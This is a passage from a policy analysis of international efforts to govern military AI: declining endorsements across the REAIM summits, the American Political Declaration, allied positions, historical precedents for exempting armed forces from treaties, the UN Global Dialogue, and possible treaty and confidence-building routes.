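Support fell from about three quarters of the states attending at The Hague to two thirds at Seoul, and then to 41 per cent on the day at A Coruña. For The Hague, Courthouse News counted 60 endorsers and 20 attending states that had not signed, while the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 endorsers in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. The Seoul figures come from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). For A Coruña, the Straits Times' *US, China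 opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters report, gives 35 of 85, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 names.

Reports disagree on whether China endorsed the 2023 text from The Hague. According to Reuters' 2026 report from A Coruña, China endorsed neither that text nor the later one from Seoul. But Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported in 2023 that China had signed, as did Courthouse News, and Lee repeated this in 2024 in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The 2026 report probably extends China's refusal in Seoul to The Hague by mistake, since it covers both summits in one sentence and calls both texts a "blueprint for action", which was the title of the Seoul text only.

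The first text, REAIM (2023), gave China little to object to. In it, governments mostly recognised risks and encouraged research, and admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. The Seoul text, which China did not join, was more specific. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) stressed the Seoul text's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That pledge is a weak explanation for China's refusal, since Xi accepted a similar but narrower principle with President Biden two months later. Fox News (2024) reported that when reporters asked about the summit, China's foreign ministry referred them to Xi's own initiative on AI governance and did not say why China had refused.

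### What signatories accepted in A Coruña

The closing text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is more practical than the earlier two. It has 21 numbered recommendations, though Reuters counted 20 principles. Signatories are to train operators before a system enters service, test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails and review operations afterwards. They are also encouraged to name an official responsible for military AI. They are to consider sharing their policies and legal review methods with other states, visiting each other's facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis.

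Under the text, governments need only "consider" risk assessments and share information "where consistent with national security". It bans no weapons, and nobody checks whether signatories follow its recommendations.

One recommendation applies directly to targeting software such as Maven. Programs that inform decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with the degree of human involvement depending on factors such as training, fatigue and the operational context. An army that followed the text would test its software specifically for targeting and record what the program proposed and what each officer decided. If a missile then hit a school, investigators could check whether the program had proposed it as a target. The army could still build and use any lawful system.

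The 2024 Seoul text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), called human control "especially crucial" in decisions to use nuclear weapons and acknowledged the American-led Political Declaration on military AI. The 2026 text mentions neither subject, but it takes note of General Assembly resolution 80/58, which the United States had voted against two months earlier. Although taking note of a resolution does not mean endorsing it, an American delegation could still have found that wording awkward to sign.

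### Which allies signed

Of NATO's 31 members besides the United States, 24 are on the Spanish ministry's list, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Türkiye. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which have defence treaties with the United States, also signed. The seven NATO members not on the list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia.

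It is harder to tell who changed position after Seoul because *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* and The Readable together name only 11 of the 61 endorsers. All 11 except the United States signed again in 2026: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine.

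At least 15 governments besides the United States must also have dropped out, because only 45 states signed in 2026, down from 61 in Seoul. Some of the seven absent NATO members are probably among them.

The late signatures are the best evidence that the American refusal did not deter allies from signing. Ten governments signed after the summit, when they could already know that Washington had not. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and the Spanish list later reached 45. The delay also suggests that some governments needed more time, perhaps for approval at home.

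States can fail to sign for many other reasons. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on the list, but in November 2026 all three proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so they evidently do not object to limits on military AI. Poland is also missing, though it had co-sponsored resolution 80/58. Russia did not sign in 2024 because the hosts had not invited it, owing to its invasion of Ukraine, DW reported.

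### What delegates said

Several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those relations, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. A government that relies on American protection may not want to annoy Washington, while one that no longer trusts that protection may want to keep every military option open in case it has to fight alone. The delegates' remarks fit both explanations, and nobody Reuters quoted said that American officials had asked an ally not to sign.

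Fear of Russia does not by itself keep a government from signing. Finland and Norway both border Russia and signed, as did Ukraine, which was at war with Russia. Fear may still have influenced Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia, depend heavily on NATO, and did not sign.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over responsible restrictions. The comparison is fair for binding limits but fits the A Coruña text less well, because signatories give up no weapons and lose little if Russia ignores it. Training and testing do take time and money, but an army that skips them risks fielding systems that fail. The Netherlands signed, and Brekelmans argued that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

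Brekelmans was realistic in Seoul about the missing powers, saying "we will never have the whole world on board", according to Asia Financial. Their absence was easier to accept while the United States was on board.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. This discomfort probably explains more of the decline than transatlantic tension does, since it can also affect the many governments that are not American allies. A defence ministry can easily agree that AI carries risks, but it has to think harder before agreeing to keep audit trails, because someone may later ask to see them.

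### The American declaration of 2023

The United States once led its allies on military AI. It presented its Political Declaration at The Hague in February 2023, and Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra thanked the US for answering the summit's call with an initiative on norms. By November, 45 countries had joined a revised version with ten measures, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Many were American allies in Europe and Asia. China preferred to work through the UN.

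Endorsers agreed to review military AI for legality and to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They also agreed to train its users, reduce unintended bias, and rely on methods and data that their own experts can audit. Each system was to have a well-defined purpose, pass rigorous tests for that purpose, and have safeguards that let operators switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. The November version dropped the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

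Much of the A Coruña text repeats these measures, so allies that signed both were mostly promising in 2026 what American officials had asked them to promise in 2023, with additions such as incident reporting and exchanges of visits. The practical recommendations alone are therefore unlikely to explain the American refusal. The change of administration in January 2025 and the new administration's general objection to international rules on AI are more plausible reasons, though both explanations are inferred from what the United States has done at the UN.

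The declaration's present standing is uncertain, because the Trump administration does not seem to have either renounced or promoted it. A non-binding declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so a government can stop supporting it without telling anyone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which contains similar principles, was still in force when the White House ordered its revision in June 2026. If the new version drops some of those principles, allies will be keeping promises that the United States wrote but no longer follows.

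The states that endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy first met in Maryland in March 2024, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal helping to lead working groups. If the United States stopped taking part, those governments could continue the work, but they would lose regular access to the officials who run the largest military AI programmes.

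### Going further than Washington

The signatures from A Coruña suggest that American allies feel free to accept a non-binding text that the United States refuses. Their votes at the UN support this, since no other NATO member opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained on it.

Allies seem more cautious when the subject is a treaty. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye all signed in A Coruña, but unlike France, Germany, Italy and Spain, they had not joined the 42 states that favoured moving towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. The difference may reflect American pressure, or Britain, Japan and South Korea may agree with Washington on the merits, as the draft articles they proposed with it in 2023 suggest. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the main Paris statement in 2025, but it had its own reasons, so an ally that takes the American position is not necessarily yielding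 to pressure.

An ally might oppose a treaty banning autonomous weapons even if Washington never mentioned the treaty. If the ally's planners expect American forces to use those weapons in a shared defence, a ban could make that defence weaker or legally awkward.

### Fighting beside American forces

An American refusal to keep or share records on its military AI would limit what a willing ally can do, because allied armies share headquarters, data and increasingly software. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in Europe. Suppose a Dutch officer there receives a list of targets. If NATO's own copy produced the list, the Netherlands can ask for the records it promised in A Coruña to keep. But if an American headquarters produced it, the officer may see only names and coordinates. The Netherlands could then approve a strike without knowing how the software had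 chosen the target or whether anyone had tested it for that task.

States dealt with a similar problem in the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, which Britain joined and the United States did not. Article 21 allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons. A member may not use them itself, and it may not expressly ask for their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively its own.

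A treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the same kind of article, which would address much of the worry about working together. But the article would be harder to apply to software, because several countries' data and programs may contribute to one decision to attack, whereas soldiers can see who fired a cluster bomb. An ally that supplied drone footage might not know that an autonomous weapon had used it. Negotiators would have to decide whether supplying data counts as taking part in the attack, and allies with close intelligence ties to the United States would want it not to count.

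### Dependence on American models

Allies increasingly depend on American AI as well as American protection. In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to some of Anthropic's models. The suspension is better evidence that foreign users of American models face a commercial and military risk of losing access than that Washington trades access to AI for diplomatic support. It is poor evidence of such a trade because it applied to people by nationality, regardless of what their governments had signed. It also came four months after A Coruña, so it cannot explain why any signature was missing there.

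How much such a loss would hurt an allied army depends on how the army gets the model. If its staff reach the model over the internet, the service can stop within minutes. If the army has its own copy, the developer may be unable to switch it off, as the California court found with the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The army would still stop receiving newer versions, and replacing a model built into a larger system takes months of testing.

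Dependence on Washington could make an ally more careful about contradicting it, or more eager to become independent. The European Union's plan to build secure computing centres for training defence models is an example of the second response, though the Commission announced it months before the suspension. It is hard to predict from either response how a government will vote on rules for weapons. A European country with its own military models might feel freer to support a treaty that Washington opposes, or it might want to keep those models unregulated.

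### Room for middle powers

The American withdrawal has left more of the work to smaller powers, several of which were already doing it. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), Hoekstra promised that his country would "remain a driving force" behind international agreements on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have since sponsored both General Assembly resolutions on the subject, and Spain ran the 2026 summit in A Coruña. In February, RSIS doubted whether there would be another summit, but Kenya, which signed in A Coruña, plans to host a fourth in April 2027.

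Middle powers have also taken the lead on civilian frontier systems. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international body to oversee it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). These governments can require American companies to test a model before selling it in their countries, even if the US government opposes the rule.

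The American armed forces do not need permission from allies such as the Netherlands or South Korea to use a weapon at home or in a war elsewhere. Allies probably have the most influence through their own defence spending. The A Coruña text recommends writing test requirements into procurement, and many of the suppliers are American. If enough allied defence ministries refused to buy targeting software without test results and audit trails, a company such as Palantir would have a reason to provide both with its product. The Pentagon might then receive them too, although it could ask for a version without them.

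## Do talks get further when military systems are left out?

Diplomats who want to keep civilian and military AI talks apart argue that armed forces guard their secrets, so negotiations that include them are likely to stall. Talks that leave them out can at least reach some agreement on hospitals, banks and commercial models. Critics answer that these talks miss the gravest risks, because AI could do its worst damage in war, and that the exemption weakens the rules that remain.

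The diplomats and the critics can both be right about the same treaty. The best evidence for the diplomats would be a government that refused a text covering its forces and then accepted one that left them out. Critics could best support their view with serious harm in the area left out, or weaker rules elsewhere because of the exemption. AI agreements are too recent to provide much evidence of either kind, but governments have exempted armed forces and weapons from other treaties for more than half a century.

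### Four earlier exclusions

The closest parallel to a civilian AI text is the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, fearing an accident at another Soviet-designed reactor. It applies only to land-based civil nuclear power plants, which leaves out submarine reactors and the reactors that make plutonium for bombs. The nuclear powers were very unlikely to discuss those with other governments. With military reactors excluded, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all joined, as did almost every other country that runs a nuclear power plant. Members report on the safety of their plants every three years and question each other's reports at a meeting in Vienna.

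Leaving out military reactors probably helped bring those countries in, but it did not make them willing to accept strict rules. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment on designing and upgrading plants to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Military secrecy had little to do with the opposition. Upgrading old reactors is expensive, and governments can resist costly civilian rules as firmly as they resist rules on military systems.

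Critics of leaving military systems out have a point, because two of the worst nuclear accidents before Chernobyl happened in 1957 at sites that made plutonium for weapons, one near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and the other at Windscale in England. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers only civilian power plants, would not have applied to either. Still, a submarine reactor and a power station are separate machines, so regulators can make the power station safer without access to the submarine. AI systems are not always separate in this way, since a navy and a bank may run the same model and be exposed to the same faults.

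Governments handled military reactors differently in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted five months after Chernobyl. The convention requires a state to warn others when radiation from an accident may cross a border, and it covers any reactor, including one on a warship. It does not require states to warn others about accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

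The treaty has been less impressive in practice. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian missile test at Nyonoksa killed five nuclear specialists. The defence ministry first blamed a liquid-fuelled engine, and the state nuclear company did not acknowledge a radioactive power source until two days later. The accident may not have met the treaty's threshold for a warning. Even so, the treaty is evidence that governments will accept some duty to warn about military systems if it concerns harm abroad and requires them to disclose little about the technology. An AI incident channel like the one between the United States and China could adopt the same rule.

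Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons do not have to open their arsenals to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty and would hardly have signed it without this exception. The exception annoyed West Germany and Japan, whose companies would face inspections that American and British competitors would not. The United States and Britain therefore offered in 1967 to open their civilian plants to inspection. The other three later made similar offers, though the IAEA inspects few of those sites.

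IAEA inspectors have caught some violations and missed others. In 1992 their samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War they missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, although American promises to defend allies are probably part of the reason. The first five countries to build nuclear weapons have never had to open their arsenals to inspection. A country may also withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine.

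Unlike the civilian AI texts, the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers technology that moves from civilian to military use. Inspectors measure civilian plutonium to check that none goes into a bomb, and they treat eight kilograms as enough to make one. An AI body with the same task would track models and chips from companies to armed forces, but resolution 79/325 probably puts that work outside the UN Panel's mandate. Tracking models would also be harder than tracking plutonium, because someone can copy a model without removing the original, so nothing would be missing from the accounts.

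In their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but left out other countries' weapons. The Soviet Union had long wanted to count British and French nuclear forces on the Western side, since these could also destroy Soviet cities. Britain and France refused, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped the demand in 1986. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. France kept 18 land-based missiles in the same range until the 1990s, and Britain kept its submarines.

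West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which the treaty did not mention, were a harder case because their nuclear warheads were American. In August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl publicly promised that his country would scrap them once the two powers had carried out the treaty, and this promise led to their removal.

The 1987 treaty dealt only with military systems, so it is a poor precedent for leaving them out, though a good one for narrow talks. It suggests that two dominant powers can reach an agreement first and leave smaller arsenals for later. But leaving those arsenals out can become a bigger problem over time. China, also outside the treaty, built a large force of the missiles it banned, and American officials cited that force along with Russian violations when the United States withdrew in 2019. Washington and Beijing could begin with a similar agreement on AI, but the countries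 left out would matter sooner, because a country can copy software much faster than it can build missiles.

Climate negotiators exempted only some military emissions, and those from bases at home still counted towards national limits. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, the Pentagon worried that limits on emissions would constrain its operations abroad, and American negotiators won two exemptions. Governments did not have to count emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, or from fuel for international voyages and flights, whether civilian or military.

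The military exemptions satisfied the Pentagon, but the United States still did not join the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had objected on other grounds, voting 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no military exemption, though governments set their own targets and in practice decide how much to report about their armed forces. Two British groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that militaries produce about 5.5 per cent of the world's emissions. The estimate is rough because many governments publish little data on military emissions. If it is nearly right, an agreement that left out every military would still cover more than nine tenths of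 emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether a tank or a lorry emits it. AI risks do not add up in this way, because a false warning in one nuclear command centre could do more damage than all the mistakes civilian chatbots make in a year.

### American opposition to the Global Dialogue

As with Kyoto, leaving out military systems did not win American support for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The non-binding resolution on the Dialogue was adopted without a vote in late August 2025, and within a month the United States had turned against it. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) treats the adoption as proof that governments can still agree on how to govern a transformative technology. That overstates the agreement, because a government can let a non-binding resolution pass without supporting it.

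On 24 September the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States in a Security Council debate on AI (Axios, 2025). "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that excessive regulation stifles innovation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest", and he called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

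Kratsios objected to international control of AI in general, not out of concern for protecting American weapons, so a clause keeping armed forces out of the Dialogue's scope could not satisfy him. He repeated the objection at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report.

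The United States did attend the first full meeting in July 2026, though at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Two weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement on AI opportunities at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The United States is therefore willing to sign multilateral texts on AI, but it prefers ones that favour growth and that it has helped to shape.

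Russia's case better supports the view that exclusion helps. Russia opposes UN talks on military AI but let the Dialogue pass, and it might have called for a vote if the mandate had included armed forces. Nobody can be sure, because the Assembly never considered such a text. Even if Russia had called for a vote, a majority could have outvoted it, so the exclusion may have made adoption easier without being necessary.

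### The July 2026 meeting in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. A UN official told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered, so the higher figure may count registrations and the lower one attendance.

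The governments did not negotiate a text. Instead, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement in a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment; human rights, especially those of children, need protection; and no single government or company can govern AI alone.

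These conclusions are modest for a meeting that had set aside the most divisive subject. None of the four areas concerns testing frontier systems or keeping control of them, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" in his opening speech. The meeting gives little support to the idea that governments will agree on the gravest civilian risks if their military systems are left out of the talks.

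The more likely explanation is that many governments came for help building their AI capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A government with few data centres and no frontier developer has good reason to ask for computing power before it asks for safety tests on models built elsewhere. It would probably have made the same request if the mandate had covered military systems.

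The main new proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Countries would share terms, risk categories and formats for reporting incidents. A developer in Nairobi could then show the same test results to regulators in Kenya, Brazil and Singapore instead of paying for three sets of tests. Chatham House says this approach cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, where most of the advanced computing power is.

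According to Tanner and colleagues, several experts at a forum on 23 July viewed the meeting positively, and more than one called it the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue may not have long to improve, since its current mandate provides for only one more session. That session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One of its co-chairs will be Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, which has sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

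#### Whether military AI came up

Guterres raised military AI at the opening session. "The global dialogue is about civilian AI. But AI does not respect that line," he said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He said the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield, and called for international law to ban weapons that take lives without human control. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, listed defence among the things AI would change.

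The scope clause did not prevent these remarks, because it limits the Dialogue's activities and not what speakers can mention, but it does make the remarks harder to follow up. None of the four thematic sessions dealt with armed forces, and the four areas of agreement address neither Guterres's warning nor his call for a ban.

Campaigners also tried to get military systems into the record. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on several uses of AI, among them "lethal-force AI applications". They cited the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, an awkward choice because it covers only non-military AI. But police also use lethal force, so a narrower request to ban armed police robots would have fit a civilian mandate and been harder to dismiss as out of scope. It would also have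 addressed a use that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out.

### A General Assembly treaty

In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended up without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross said afterwards that states "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states" in the General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, but did not say where they should negotiate it. The Future of Life Institute urged frustrated governments to move to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", which sounds like the General Assembly but could mean a new conference.

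Governments have used both routes before when a forum that needed consensus failed them.

| Treaty | Where consensus failed | How states finished it | The United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly vote, 158-3-5 | All signed; the first and last never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Landmines, 1997 | CCW | Process led by Canada, with final talks in Oslo | None joined |
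| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW | Process led by Norway, with final talks in Dublin | None joined |
| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conference in New York | General Assembly vote, 154-3-23 | China joined in 2020; the United States signed but never ratified; Russia did not sign |

The Assembly can act quickly once a treaty text exists. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. If the CCW's experts finished a good text on autonomous weapons and Russia then refused to make it binding, another state that supports a treaty could present the text to the Assembly as one in 2028. That possibility might make Russia more cautious about allowing a strong text.

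The Assembly could also call a negotiating conference now and let it decide by vote. The October resolution passed in committee with far more than the two-thirds majority that important questions require. But a conference could lose some of those votes, because a government can support negotiations in principle and still prefer the CCW, as most states did at the New York consultations in 2025. Others may hesitate when the text would bind them.

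Universal membership is the Assembly's main advantage. Bruun and colleagues point out that every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. Egypt, which the CCW shut out of its informal meetings in November, would take part as a full member. Negotiators could also cover police and border forces, because the Assembly's mandate is not limited to the conduct of war.

Even without the major military powers, the states that joined could agree to keep human control over their own weapons, refuse to export autonomous weapons that fail that standard, and make violations a crime under national law. Drafters would need to avoid the mistake in the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it and, thirty years later, still has not. An autonomous weapons treaty that required American or Russian ratification would again give each of them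 a veto.

### A treaty outside the UN

A group of governments could also write a treaty without a UN mandate. In October 1996, a few months after a CCW conference had agreed only to restrict landmines, Canada's foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited other states to return the next year and sign a ban. They did so 14 months later. The organisers could move quickly because they chose the aim first and then invited governments that accepted it.

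The landmine talks are also a direct test of whether to grant an exclusion. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception that would let it keep mines in South Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States, the most powerful potential member, did not join. The treaty kept a rule without exceptions, and its members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. An exception for Korea might have brought in the United States with little humanitarian harm, since few civilians live in the heavily guarded border zone, but it might also have led other countries to ask for exceptions for their own borders.

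A treaty can influence companies in countries that don't join it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Some foreign banks and pension funds had already refused to invest in companies that made them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put similar pressure on drone makers that need foreign investors or customers. The effect would be weaker on a company whose main customer is the Pentagon, and weaker still on a state-owned Russian or Chinese factory.

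Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty at the November conference, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). If most of them joined one, they would form a large bloc with few of the weapons. Members could still do useful work on verification by opening their testing records to each other and finding out which checks reveal changes to a drone's software. A major power that later considered joining would then have a tested system to examine.

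Members of an outside treaty could also influence what the CCW does. In 2011 the United States proposed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was much weaker than the 2008 treaty, and Russia and China supported it. About 50 states blocked it because it would have made weapons they had just banned look acceptable. The consensus rule that Russia used in November 2026 would also let treaty supporters block a weak CCW text in 2028. Having their own treaty would make them less afraid that blocking the text would leave them with no agreement.

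The landmine treaty has weakened in the part of Europe where members feel most threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced they were leaving because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem sooner, because several of its potential members are already buying drones in response to the war in Ukraine. A government that expects to fight Russia is unlikely to give up a weapon Russia is using, even if it signed the treaty in calmer times.

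Landmines were also easier to ban than autonomous weapons because a soldier can recognise a mine by looking at it, whereas an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remote-controlled one. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of thousands of injured civilians, but a photograph of a drone's victim does not show whether the drone was autonomous.

### Smaller agreements to reduce accidents

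Confidence-building measures are the least ambitious route because they do not limit any weapon. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 Guterres encouraged states to consider such measures for military AI at the regional level. Neighbours could exchange their policies on autonomous weapons, announce large drone exercises in advance or agree on how to report an accident. These measures would not need a majority at the UN or the consent of the United States, Russia or China.

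India and Pakistan have an obvious reason to discuss military systems. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that during their recent conflict, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time, according to the United Nations account. He was accusing India, his country's enemy, and the account gives no detail on how autonomous the munitions were. But both countries have drones, and a drone that crosses the border by mistake could look like the start of an attack.

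India and Pakistan already have agreements of this kind, with gaps. In 2005 they promised to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but not cruise missiles or drones. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Nobody died, and India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately.

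A short addition could require India or Pakistan to call the other's military operations room within minutes if one of its uncrewed weapons leaves its planned route and may cross the border. The caller would give the weapon's position and course and say whether it carried a warhead, but would disclose nothing about its software. The two countries' military operations directors already have a telephone line, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. If India called, Pakistan would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, which might come too late for a fast missile but would leave more time for a slow drone crossing 50 kilometres of desert.
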